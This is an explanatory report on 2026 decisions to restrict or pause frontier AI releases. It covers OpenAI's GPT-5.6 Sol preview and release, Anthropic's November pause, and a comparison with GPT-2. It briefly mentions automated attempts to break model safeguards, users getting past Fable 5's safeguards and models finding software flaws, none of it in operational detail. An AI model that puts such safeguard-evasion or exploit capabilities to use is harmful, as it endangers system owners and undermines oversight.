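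OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that they were organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people including those who defend computer systems.

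In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "critical" threshold. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attempts to break the safeguards, roughly half the chip capacity it had used to train GPT-3.

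On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released the model to everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration approved the release after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. An executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. But the government made its request to OpenAI within two weeks of forcing a rival's product off the market, and Altman's memo describes officials approving individual customers. The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to comply.

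### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of frontier models more capable than any it had released before (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and would wait until they improved. It had also limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

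Amodei's essay describes a pause on releases and a separate six-week delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model, which Johnson's report treats as the same decision. The pause has no end date. Anthropic moved the pretraining from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also distinguishes the two decisions and adds that no security incident prompted the training delay.

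Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's restraint can spread, because recruits and customers reward it and competitors copy it. He rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and wants Congress to regulate the pace of development. A competitor might equally use the six-week pause to take Anthropic's customers. The pause also uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models, based on Amodei's figure for that lead.

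### Compared with 2019

| Case | Harm feared | Evidence shown | Who decided | Time until public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Samples of text | OpenAI | Nine months for the largest version |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Repaired flaws in widely used software | Anthropic | Two months, for a newer model with safeguards |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Users getting past its safeguards | None in the order itself | US Commerce Department | Back after 19 days |
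| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | OpenAI's tests, which found no complete attack | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Misuse | The company's judgment of its classifiers | Anthropic | Not set |

The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had examined and fixed flaws that Mythos Preview found, so its ability to find them was beyond reasonable doubt. Any estimate of the damage criminals would have done with it is still a forecast, as it was for GPT-2. The evidence for restrictions became weaker as the year went on. Outsiders could partly check the case for restricting Mythos Preview, but they could not check the government's reasons for its June order, and for the November pause they have to rely on Anthropic's opinion of its own classifiers.

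The meaning of "release" has also changed. GPT-2's staged release ended with its weights published online, but none of the restricted models of 2026 was headed for that. Even in general release, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 stayed on computers their developers controlled, which is why Anthropic could switch a model off within hours of receiving a government letter. A government could not have an open model withdrawn this way, because nobody controls all the copies. Developer control also meant that Fable 5's users lost access for almost three weeks over a technique that may have added nothing to what attackers could already do.

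Delaying wider access to Mythos Preview helps most if its partners use the time to finish their repairs, and they may not have long. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark less than a month after Anthropic estimated that rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months. The period Anthropic gave began in December 2026. If a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model, restrictions on Mythos will no longer keep such abilities from attackers.
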